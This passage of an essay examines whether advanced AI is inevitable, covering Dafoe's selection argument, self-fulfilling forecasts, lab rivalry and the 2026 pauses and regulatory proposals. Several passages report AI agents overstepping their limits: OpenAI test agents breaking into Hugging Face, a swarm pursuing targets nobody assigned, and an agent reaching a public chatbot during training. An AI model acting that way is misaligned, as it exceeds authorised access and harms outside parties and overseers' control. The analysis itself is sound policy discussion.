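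The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, which the authors admit are very uncertain, but they publish their formulas, so readers can recalculate the result with other figures. They also say that the strategic room for a moratorium currently looks limited. They think it is growing because governments and the public have taken loss of control more seriously since 2023. This is plausible, though most of their evidence is open letters, polls and new safety institutes, and few of those show how much a government would give up to avoid the danger.

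### Dafoe's selection argument

In all these models, players consider what others will do. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a structural argument in 2015 that doesn't need such players. He calls the mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

Dafoe was puzzled by a split among people who study technology. Those who look closely at how an invention came about see people arguing, changing their minds and choosing between designs, and they tend to conclude that nothing was determined. Those who look across centuries see steady trends that no one seems to control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares the second group to someone who notices that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. The pattern is real even if nobody can yet explain it, and people who study how wind makes ripples shouldn't dismiss it.

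He explains the long trends by selection. A community can choose how it wants to live, but it needs resources to keep going and has to survive competition with its neighbours. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. They face this pressure whether or not they want the technology or believe it is inevitable.

Critics of determinism often say that technology only opens a door. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the version in Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, in which people choose first to open the door by inventing something and then to walk through it by using it. Dafoe accepts the image but replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

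Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years, Japan turned away from firearms and limited contact with the outside world. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within about 15 years the old regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn all they could about Western industry. Dafoe exaggerates when he says that Japan had forgotten how to make guns, since gunsmiths still made some and farmers used them to scare off animals. But Japan had certainly fallen far behind, and foreign power made it change course, whatever the Japanese thought about the future of technology.

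He also cites the historian Thomas Hughes on electricity in Britain. Local power stations suited British ideas about local democracy, and they lasted until around the Second World War, when the country could no longer afford their extra cost and adopted more of a national grid. The pressure to change was partly economic and became critical during a war.

Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and do so more readily when competition between states is stronger. In their account, competition works by making leaders more willing to pass policies that speed up adoption. That supports Dafoe's view that competition matters, but not the idea that it works regardless of what leaders believe, because leaders respond to the threats they perceive.

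### Where selection applies

Dafoe's argument is strongest when some group already has a useful technology and others have to decide whether to copy it. Japan couldn't remove the threat of Perry's steamships by declining to build its own. Once a capable AI system is on sale, a firm that refuses to use it may lose customers to firms that don't, and an army may have to adopt it because its enemy has. The argument also explains why countries that stop developing AI might not be able to stay out for long if one country continues.

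But selection only starts once somebody adopts the technology. If every developer capable of building a more powerful system held back, no group would have the advantage that forces the rest to follow. Dafoe's argument gives a reason to expect that somebody will eventually go ahead, especially as training gets cheaper. It can't show that the few companies now at the frontier would break an agreement to stop.

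Competition also takes time to have an effect. Japan's refusal lasted about two centuries, helped by the sea around it. If the pressure takes decades to harm those who resist it, it is very little evidence of whether AI will arrive this year or in ten years, which is the question that matters for a pause. Competition can also be weak. Dafoe acknowledges that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era. Sweden and Switzerland are still rich and independent without nuclear weapons.

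The argument fails for a technology that destroys the people who adopt it along with everyone else. Selection favours steamships because a country with steamships does better than one without them. A superintelligence that escaped human control would not leave its builders better off than their rivals. Dafoe partly allows for this in his thesis, where he places environmental selection above military and economic competition because a civilisation can beat its neighbours and still ruin the environment it lives in. But environmental selection acts only after the damage is done, and there is no other world whose failure we could learn from.

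In practice, governments and companies imagine what competition would do to them and act beforehand. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than crash one plane after another. This makes selection much faster, but it also makes the outcome depend on beliefs again, because a badly built wind tunnel can mislead designers in a way that a real crash would not. A government that adopts a technology because it wrongly expects a rival to do so is responding to its own model of competition, and it is back in the assurance game.

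Dafoe addresses the complaint that calling AGI inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. He answers that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what is possible, so they don't waste effort where the system will counteract it. That is sensible advice, but it applies equally to people who think nothing can be done. If the race is an assurance game, treating it as natural selection would lead them to give up on an agreement that every side would want to keep.

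Developers may well face both kinds of pressure. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* is highly critical of AI companies, yet it grants that the system wouldn't let them stop even if they wanted to, because employees would leave for competitors, valuations would collapse, investors would sue and China would carry on. Two of these pressures depend on others continuing. If every frontier developer stopped, including those in China, employees would have no rival frontier project to join, and no country would be pulling ahead. Valuations would probably still fall, because investors have paid for growth that a joint halt would postpone. Some developers might therefore want to continue even if they were sure that everyone else would stop.

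## How the claim can make itself true

A developer's reasons for racing depend partly on whether it expects its rivals to race. If claims that advanced AI is inevitable strengthen that expectation, they may help bring about what they predict. The sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with a fictional bank.

Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. In his example, the Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. People queue to withdraw their savings, the queue convinces others that the rumour must be right, and within two days the bank fails. The bank had been sound, but no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. Predictions about Halley's comet don't work like this, because they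 can't affect its orbit.

In another of his examples, two countries believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and their stockpiles grow until the expectation of war helps cause it.

To show that belief in inevitability has worked this way for AI, one would have to establish four things:

1. The outcome was open beforehand.
2. The people concerned really held the belief.
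3. The belief changed what they did.
4. What they did produced the outcome.

The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, offers a test for the last two. A belief helped to cause an outcome if the outcome would have changed had the belief been different and everything else the same. He applies this to Merton's main case, in which white Americans believed that black Americans were less intelligent, gave them worse schools, and then cited black students' results as proof. Biggs suspects that the belief was largely an excuse for hatred and fear, so correcting it might not have improved the schools. The same doubt applies to a developer who calls AI inevitable but would want to build it anyway.

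Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening. Merton's depositors, for example, don't realise that they are ruining the bank. British drivers know they keep to the left only because everyone else does, so Biggs classes this as a convention. Some AI developers understand their part in the race quite well. Anthropic, for example, warned in 2023 that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous AI. To the extent that developers understand their part, their race resembles a convention, and people can change a convention quickly if they all expect the change. Sweden's drivers moved from the left to the right early one morning in September 1967, after years of preparation.

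People can build advanced AI because they believed that somebody would. Their belief would then have helped make the AI exist, but it can't make the AI inevitable, since that would mean somebody would have built it whatever anyone believed or decided. If a prophecy comes true by persuading people, that is evidence that the outcome was not inevitable. Even so, as Merton observes, the prophet will cite what happened as proof of having been right.

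### Forecasts that engineers work to meet

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years. Chip companies began to plan around this prediction, known as Moore's law. Their laboratories worked harder when they were about to fall behind it, and other firms designed products for chips that didn't exist yet. Governments subsidised companies that might miss the predicted date. From the 1990s, the industry published shared roadmaps of what each stage of manufacturing would have to achieve and when. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore's view that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

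*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) argues that a forecast can help make itself true when people turn promises into requirements. Van Lente and Arie Rip, a science policy scholar, later described this process as a cycle. Researchers promise that a technology will do something valuable. If funders accept the promise, they set aside money and ask for results by a certain date. The researchers then have to deliver what they promised or be judged to have failed.

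One of Van Lente's cases is the worldwide race for high-definition television. Japanese engineers had a working system by the 1980s, and European governments and companies paid for a rival one because they feared losing their electronics industry. Their fear of falling behind created a real race, but they spent years on an analogue design that soon became obsolete. American engineers developed a digital system, and Europe abandoned its own design in 1993.

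The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, argues that steady patterns of technical progress last partly because engineers believe they will. Moore's law is the usual example, but he points out that hardly anyone had studied its causes when he was writing. His own example is the supercomputer industry, where people broadly agreed from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s on how fast the machines would improve, for instance tenfold every five years. The designer of one machine, the ETA10, told MacKenzie he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told the designer to expect chips about four times as fast, so he had to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once.

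The forecast also discouraged designers from building the fastest machine possible. A faster machine cost more and was more likely to fail, so they used the expected rate of improvement to decide how fast was fast enough. A shared forecast can therefore set the pace of competition as well as encourage people to take part.

MacKenzie denies that every prophecy fulfils itself, since many widely held predictions about technology turn out false. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz in about a decade, but they produced too much heat, and in 2004 the company cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip. Moore's 1975 revision is another reason for caution about calling his law self-fulfilling, because a forecaster who adjusts a law to fit events is partly following them. Mollick (2006) finds the law's reputation for accuracy hard to reconcile with its record. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind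 of Thing Is Moore’s Law?* takes the view that physical limits and people's pronouncements both shape the pace of progress.

AI's scaling laws are a similar case. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that language models' prediction errors shrink by predictable amounts as developers add computing power, data and parameters. A company can use this trend to decide how large its next model should be and order the chips years ahead. But researchers measured the trend before anyone used it as a target, and belief alone could not have made larger models better.

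People can also use a forecast as an excuse. Sally Wyatt, who studies digital technology and society, calls this justificatory determinism. For example, an employer might tell staff that new technology leaves no choice but to cut jobs, when managers have chosen to cut them. The employer doesn't have to believe the excuse for it to work. Similarly, an insincere claim that AI is inevitable could make itself true if investors, officials or competitors took it seriously.

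### Laboratories founded against one another

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Altman, Musk and others started OpenAI the following year, partly so that Google wouldn't be the first to build advanced AI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk set up xAI in March 2023 and that month also signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

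Each new laboratory gave the next founders more reason to believe that others would build advanced AI. Biggs describes the same pattern in a bank run, where each withdrawal makes the remaining depositors more likely to think the bank is failing. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015, Google had few serious rivals in pursuing human-level AI. By 2023, anyone who predicted a race among several rich companies was describing one that was already under way.

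New laboratories also seem to have made older ones hurry. OpenAI's founders meant to keep Google from winning, but they ended up giving it a reason to go faster. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. By 2021 Google had built a capable chatbot but kept it from the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced a competitor in less than ten weeks. Satya Nadella, whose company, Microsoft, was OpenAI's main backer, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

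This is good evidence that the founders' decisions affected the pace of AI, but weaker evidence that a belief in inevitability caused those decisions. The founders also wanted to make discoveries, run their own organisations and, in some cases, get rich. DeepMind's founders weren't responding to a rival. Musk's fear of Hassabis was about who would control AI, and he could have had that fear without thinking AI was unstoppable. Still, the belief in inevitability makes a new company look like the only useful response to a feared rival, while someone who thinks the rival can be stopped might pay for lobbyists instead of engineers.

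### Money raised on a forecast

AI companies need to raise money long before their next models earn any. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the industry, argues that these companies keep attracting investment by insisting that AGI is close. It adds that talk of AGI makes AI seem inevitable by implying that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. The investment can then help confirm the forecast. Investors pay for chips, and developers use them to train a better model, which makes the next forecast more convincing.

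Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up despite doubts about whether AGI is feasible. He attributes this to "deep hype", meaning promises about a future too distant and ill-defined for anyone to check them now. Unlike ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, deep hype can survive because the promised future can always be postponed. This is a theory drawn from what AGI's promoters have said. Testing it would require asking investors what they expected, since many of them may have been investing in ordinary software with good sales prospects.

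Vague promises can also have the opposite effect. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines organic electronics and the use of nanotechnology to deliver drugs. Policymakers liked the broad promises in both fields, but nobody had said what customers would buy, so firms waited for others to invest first. That made the promises harder to keep. AI developers avoided this partly because chatbots and coding tools soon showed what people would pay for, which suggests that it took working products as well as grand forecasts to get investment started.

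A forecast can attract plenty of money and still not come true. In the 1980s the US government spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for machines with broad intelligence and worried that Japan would get them first. The AI Now Institute says the programme failed even by its own standards. The computers of the time were far too weak to support that kind of intelligence.

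Biggs describes investment bubbles as prophecies that fulfil themselves only for a while. People invest because they expect high returns, and earlier investors are paid with new investors' money until that money runs out. But a bubble can leave something useful behind. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid huge amounts of optical cable, encouraged by a widely repeated claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and a colleague found that traffic was doubling about once a year. Many of the companies went bankrupt, but the cable stayed in the ground, and others later used it cheaply. AI investors could also be wrong about their profits and still pay for the data centres in which somebody builds advanced AI.

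### Governments and rivals abroad

A government that thinks AI is coming anyway may decide that regulation would only help another country win. The AI Now Institute argues that AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations acted mainly as enablers of American companies. At a Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

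The argument doesn't always persuade legislators, though. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and some supporters said that state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. When governments hold back from regulating AI, they may be responding to lobbying or a general dislike of regulation rather than to any belief about the future.

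For the claim to make itself true by weakening regulation, the weaker rules also have to change what developers build. If the main American safety bills of 2025 would have added only about 1% to the cost of training, as Scott Alexander estimated, then blocking them hardly brought advanced AI closer. A government that refused even to discuss a treaty because it thought China would never agree would do much more to make the claim true.

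Werner calls American talk of an AI race with China a self-fulfilling prophecy and a feedback loop. To win support and avoid unwelcome rules, companies and investors tell the US government that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world. If Chinese leaders believe this too, they have reason to catch up at any cost or to stop the Americans by other means, possibly by seizing Taiwan. American officials would then cite China's behaviour as proof that they were right.

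The steps are plausible, but the essay gives no direct evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. It cites American controls on chip exports and China's restrictions on selling gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. But China had a reason to respond to the American controls whatever Americans were saying about superintelligence. Alexander thinks China's strategy is to follow closely and use AI widely, which suggests that the rhetoric may not have convinced Chinese leaders yet.

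Chinese officials also make a version of this claim. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a comparison by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force that called for leadership. They may have copied one another, or they may all have seen the same technology and drawn the same conclusion. The comparison shows that people who call AI inevitable can still want governments to act, usually by investing in it.

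### Opponents who give up

People who dislike a technology may not resist it if they think resistance is useless. MacKenzie gives the example of more accurate nuclear missiles. Some people feared that greater accuracy would make a surprise attack tempting, because a country could hope to destroy its enemy's missiles before they were launched. But they often didn't oppose the improvements, because they assumed that these were inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop them. MacKenzie says their silence helped make the improvements possible.

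Psychologists have tested whether people come to like what they think is bound to happen. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 people shortly before the 2000 American presidential election. They gave different groups different odds that George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate as more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, even if he belonged to the other party. People who supported neither party did not. In a second study, 203 students rated changes in tuition fees as more desirable when they thought the changes were more likely, but only when the changes were large. In both studies, people adjusted their opinions when the outcome mattered to them.

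Whether people see a change as certain or only likely seems to greatly affect how they respond to it. In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some people that a lower speed limit would definitely come into force, and others that it probably would but might still fail. The first group supported lower limits more than people who had heard of no such plan, and the second group supported them less. People apparently accept a restriction they can't avoid, but resent one they might still escape. If this holds for AI, calling it inevitable would reduce opposition, while calling it very likely might increase it.

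In three field studies published in 2018, Laurin compared people's opinions just before and after a change took effect. People became more favourable to all three changes: San Franciscans to a ban on plastic water bottles, Ontarians to a ban on smoking in certain places, and Americans to Donald Trump's presidency. Expecting the changes had not fully reconciled people to them. People may therefore be most willing to oppose advanced AI before it arrives, and accept it more readily once they are living with it.

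These studies measured opinions about elections, fees and local rules, not AI, and people may keep campaigning against something even after their opinion of it improves. There are also signs that the American public hasn't given up. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that residents had helped to block or delay by early 2025, though less than a third of that was blocked outright. Many of the residents objected to noise, water use or electricity prices, and could slow some of AI's construction without having a view on whether AI was inevitable.

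### When commitments become requirements

If belief in inevitability did persuade companies and investors to commit to AI, it put them in the position Winner describes, in which people who have chosen a technology have to provide whatever it needs. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the company's annual revenue at the time. The biggest American technology companies planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment in 2026 alone.

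A compulsion that people have created can still be real. Someone who takes out a large mortgage because they wrongly expect house prices to rise still has to repay it after learning of the mistake. Similarly, a company that ordered chips because it thought a race was unavoidable has to pay for them even if it later decides otherwise. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that Bareis and Katzenbach expect a "lock-in" of this kind, in which investments have to earn returns and promises have to be kept.

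Changing people's minds may not be enough to stop a prophecy that has been fulfilling itself for years. Merton thought people could break the circle only by abandoning the belief that started it, but he didn't expect them to do so just because somebody had told them the truth. Deposit insurance, which the United States introduced in 1933, stopped most bank runs without requiring people to trust their banks, because depositors no longer lost anything by leaving their money in a bank while others withdrew theirs.

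However, these commitments require a company to earn revenue, and training a more powerful model is only one way to do that. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre at 8% interest and repays it in equal instalments over five years, or about $2.5 billion a year. If it normally uses 40% of the chips to train new models and the rest to serve customers, halting training for six months leaves it paying about $500 million for idle chips. It can reduce this loss by renting out those chips or using them to serve more customers with its existing models.

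Investors may be harder to satisfy than lenders, because they have paid for growth. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its new shareholders will presumably expect its models to keep improving. A pause it could once have explained to a few private backers would now show up in its published results and share price. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh its stated mission and the people it affects against shareholders' returns. The law doesn't oblige it to train the most powerful model it can.

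The commitments also affect other companies. A rival's order for a million chips is better evidence of its intentions than any speech about inevitability. In an assurance game, large orders therefore lead each side to expect the other to race, which gives both good reason to race. Someone studying the industry at that point would find real debts and rivals, and might not notice that a forecast had helped create them.

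### Whether profit explains it all

Perhaps the claims have very little effect. On this view, companies build AI because the technology works and customers pay for it, and their executives call it inevitable because a profitable, fast-moving industry looks that way from the inside. The talk would then increase as the industry speeds up, without causing it to speed up.

The history of AI partly supports this. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace such claims back to 1961, when the AI pioneer John McCarthy argued that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would design ever better machines. People held such beliefs for half a century without producing anything close to human-level AI. Progress came quickly only after computers became much more powerful and the internet supplied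 enormous amounts of text. Jensen Huang's argument for moving fast is also consistent with this, since it doesn't rely on inevitability.

The early history of today's AI companies is harder to explain by profit. OpenAI started as a nonprofit with no product, and its founders discussed whether AI could be stopped before they discussed staff pay. Anthropic's founders left jobs at a leading laboratory to start a new one. Musk and other donors gave money when no reliable sales figures existed. Beliefs about the future, including fears about who would control it, must have influenced decisions more then than they do now that the leading companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

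It therefore seems likely that belief mattered most when people were founding the laboratories, and that profit and contracts have since become much of the reason development continues. Both explanations can be true. To see how they differ, suppose people put the chance of advanced AI arriving within ten years at either 20% or 80%, and then act on that estimate.

| What drives AI development | Actual chance if people expect 20% | Actual chance if people expect 80% |
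|---|---|---|
| Profit and capability alone | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly profit, with some effect of belief | 50% | 70% |
| Belief alone | 20% | 80% |
| Profit, but alarm leads to restraint | 60% | 20% |

When only belief matters, both forecasts are exactly right, although they contradict each other. When belief has some effect, an optimist who expected 80% is close to right and may never learn that the optimism added 20 points. When alarm leads to restraint, both forecasts are badly wrong. So checking whether one forecast came true isn't enough to tell which row describes the world.

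### Forecasts that defeat themselves

In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true. President Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may be an example. In March 1963 he said he was haunted by the possibility that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Five years later governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and today nine countries have such weapons. His warning doesn't fully explain the difference, since many countries also gave up the idea because of the cost or because an ally had promised to defend them. But few governments would have negotiated a treaty if they had thought it was certain to fail.

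Alarm about AI has also produced some restraint, such as OpenAI's pause in September 2026 and the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. The people behind them were reacting partly to accidents and test results, not only to forecasts. No developer has yet stopped for long enough to show that alarm can outweigh competition.

Alarm about AI can also speed up its development. The AI Now Institute claims that people who warn about existential risk have done as much as anyone to help the industry grow, because they make AI sound immensely powerful and encourage the United States to keep it from China. The best example is OpenAI, which was founded partly out of fear of Google. But some of the same warnings have also led people to campaign for a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if it is built with present methods, wants governments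 to create the ability to halt AI development worldwide.

A warning may be more likely to lead to restraint if it includes a way to avoid the danger. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, with about 27,000 participants, to study messages meant to frighten people into changing their behaviour. The messages generally worked, and worked better when they also told people how to avoid the danger. Most of the studies were about matters such as health, where a person can act alone. An equivalent warning about AI would be that the danger is serious but governments and companies can still stop it together. Someone who hears only that AI is dangerous and unstoppable has more reason to want a good position in the race to build it.

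### Evidence that could settle it

According to Biggs, economic historians test whether a panic brought down a bank by trying to predict bank failures from the banks' finances and outside economic shocks. If these don't explain a failure, a self-fulfilling panic becomes more plausible. A researcher could do the same with AI by predicting each company's spending from its revenue, the price of chips and the progress of its models. If a company spent much more than predicted, the belief that advanced AI is inevitable might be part of the reason, though the cause could equally be something the researcher had failed to measure.

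The order of events would also help. If executives began to call AI inevitable only after sales took off, the claim is probably a by-product. If investors and founders said so privately before there were sales, and cited it in making decisions, belief becomes a better explanation. Courts can force companies to release records of private discussions, as the emails between Altman and Musk show. Minutes showing that a board considered a pause and rejected it because "someone else will" would be better evidence than any number of public essays, particularly if the board had concluded that the company could afford to pause.

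An experiment could measure how the claim affects officials and the public. Researchers might give thousands of people the same facts about AI but tell one group that its arrival is certain, another that it is likely, and a third that it depends on what governments decide. They could then compare support for regulation and, more usefully, how many people in each group wrote to a legislator when given the chance. This would show whether the claim changes what people do, but not whether their actions change what developers build.

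Share prices could show whether investors think that nothing can stop AI. If they do, Anthropic's share price should hardly move on news that the United States and China are more likely to agree to a halt. If the shares of several frontier developers fell sharply on such news, investors would be treating a joint halt as a real possibility, whatever the companies' executives were saying.

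## Coordinated restraint among AI developers

The developers' argument depends on the premise that attempts to agree on joint restraint will fail. Before 2026, few developers had given up much for the sake of restraint, so people mostly defended this premise with general views about rivalry. In 2026, some leading developers slowed down temporarily, and several asked for rules that would slow everyone.

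A developer can slow down regardless of what others do (unilateral restraint), promise to slow down if others do (conditional restraint), or be required by a government to slow down (legal restraint). A developer may fail at one of these and manage another. For instance, a company that drops its own safety pledge under competitive pressure may still obey a law that also binds its competitors.

### Slowing down alone

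In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original promise did not depend on what its competitors did, but under the new version Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over them. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* explains the company's reasoning, which is the safer hands argument applied to pausing.

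Yet Anthropic and OpenAI each showed some restraint in 2026 without waiting for the other. Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, from general release between February and June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

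InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task in September. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

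Anthropic's longest training delay became widely known on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment (how far it behaves as people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

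These pauses were short and partial. Amodei acknowledges in a note that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

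A six-week delay also matters less when AI development is faster. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At twice last year's speed, a developer could stop work for six weeks and still make about 77% more progress over the year than it made the year before.

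Amodei wrote in January that slowing AI substantially was untenable, but by November he called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. The two statements are consistent only if he now thinks a developer can slow down more than he thought in January. Two of the leading developers have shown that they can lose several weeks and stay at the frontier, but none has tried losing a year.

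### Promising to slow down if others do

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said on 4 June that the world would benefit from being able to slow AI development down or halt it for a while. It wanted frontier developers to build a coordinated, verifiable mechanism for this (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). They would use it if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage.

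The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was no chance of a slowdown because "Elon Musk would never slow down", and that China was not the main reason (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

On 12 September Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slower pace worldwide. He had considered the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt premature. He wrote that studying the dangers of the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) gives Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems across the industry had begun to help build their successors, and in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of agents had gone after targets that nobody had given them.

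Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed publicly that the pace should be slower. Giansiracusa could still be right about Musk, because leaders can endorse a slowdown without carrying it out, and Musk's company was increasing its spending on AI at the time.

Conditional promises can fail to produce restraint even when everyone means them. Suppose two developers each promise, "I will slow down if you do." Both keep their word if they both slow down, but they also keep it if they both race. To start slowing down, the developers need to agree on a date or a trigger, for example that every signatory will stop large training runs 30 days after the fifth company signs.

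The condition for bringing an agreement into force must not be too demanding. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several never have. Even so, by the end of 2025 North Korea was the only country that had tested a nuclear weapon this century. Countries can therefore hold back for a long time under an agreement that isn't legally in force, provided each can see what the others are doing.

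Some developers may not want a joint halt even if one were possible. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first depends on what anyone else does. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If Amodei would say no, Anthropic would object to a halt even with perfect coordination. He would then be defending continued development on its merits, with little reliance on the claim that someone else will build powerful AI anyway.

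### Slowing down by law

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI said in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", had to settle the rules. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July also appealed to government. By November Amodei had come to a similar view, writing that only a law could ensure that everyone complied.

Amodei wants American legislation built on five principles:

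1. Developers assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models and can block a dangerous one.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit keeps AI from building its own successors without people.
5. The law slows the most powerful models directly.

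Congress could cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or release models above certain levels of ability until their safeguards catch up. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, prefers the second option. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

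The speed limit is a waiting period. After training a significantly more powerful model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with 14 days and exempts safety work. Suppose a model takes g days to help build the next one, and the company must wait w days first. Then

most generations in a year = 365/(g + w).

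| Days needed per generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

If a generation takes four months, a 14-day wait slows the cycle by only about a tenth. The wait matters far more if AI speeds up its own development. Under a 90-day rule, a company could complete at most about four generations a year, even if each one took no time to build. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, and the arithmetic supports the comparison. But researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the actual slowdown would be smaller. A company might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more powerful than the last.

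A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Society could relax these limits as safety methods improved. A developer would have to prove its safeguards adequate before crossing each threshold. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could monitor what the model was doing.

OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability p_i to each piece of text that actually comes next, then over N pieces

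perplexity = (1/p_1 × 1/p_2 × ... × 1/p_N)^(1/N).

A model that gives each correct piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions lower that number. But models divide text differently, and one that gave the same passage the same overall probability using half as many pieces would have a perplexity of 64. Developers would therefore have to agree on the text and the method of counting before comparing scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

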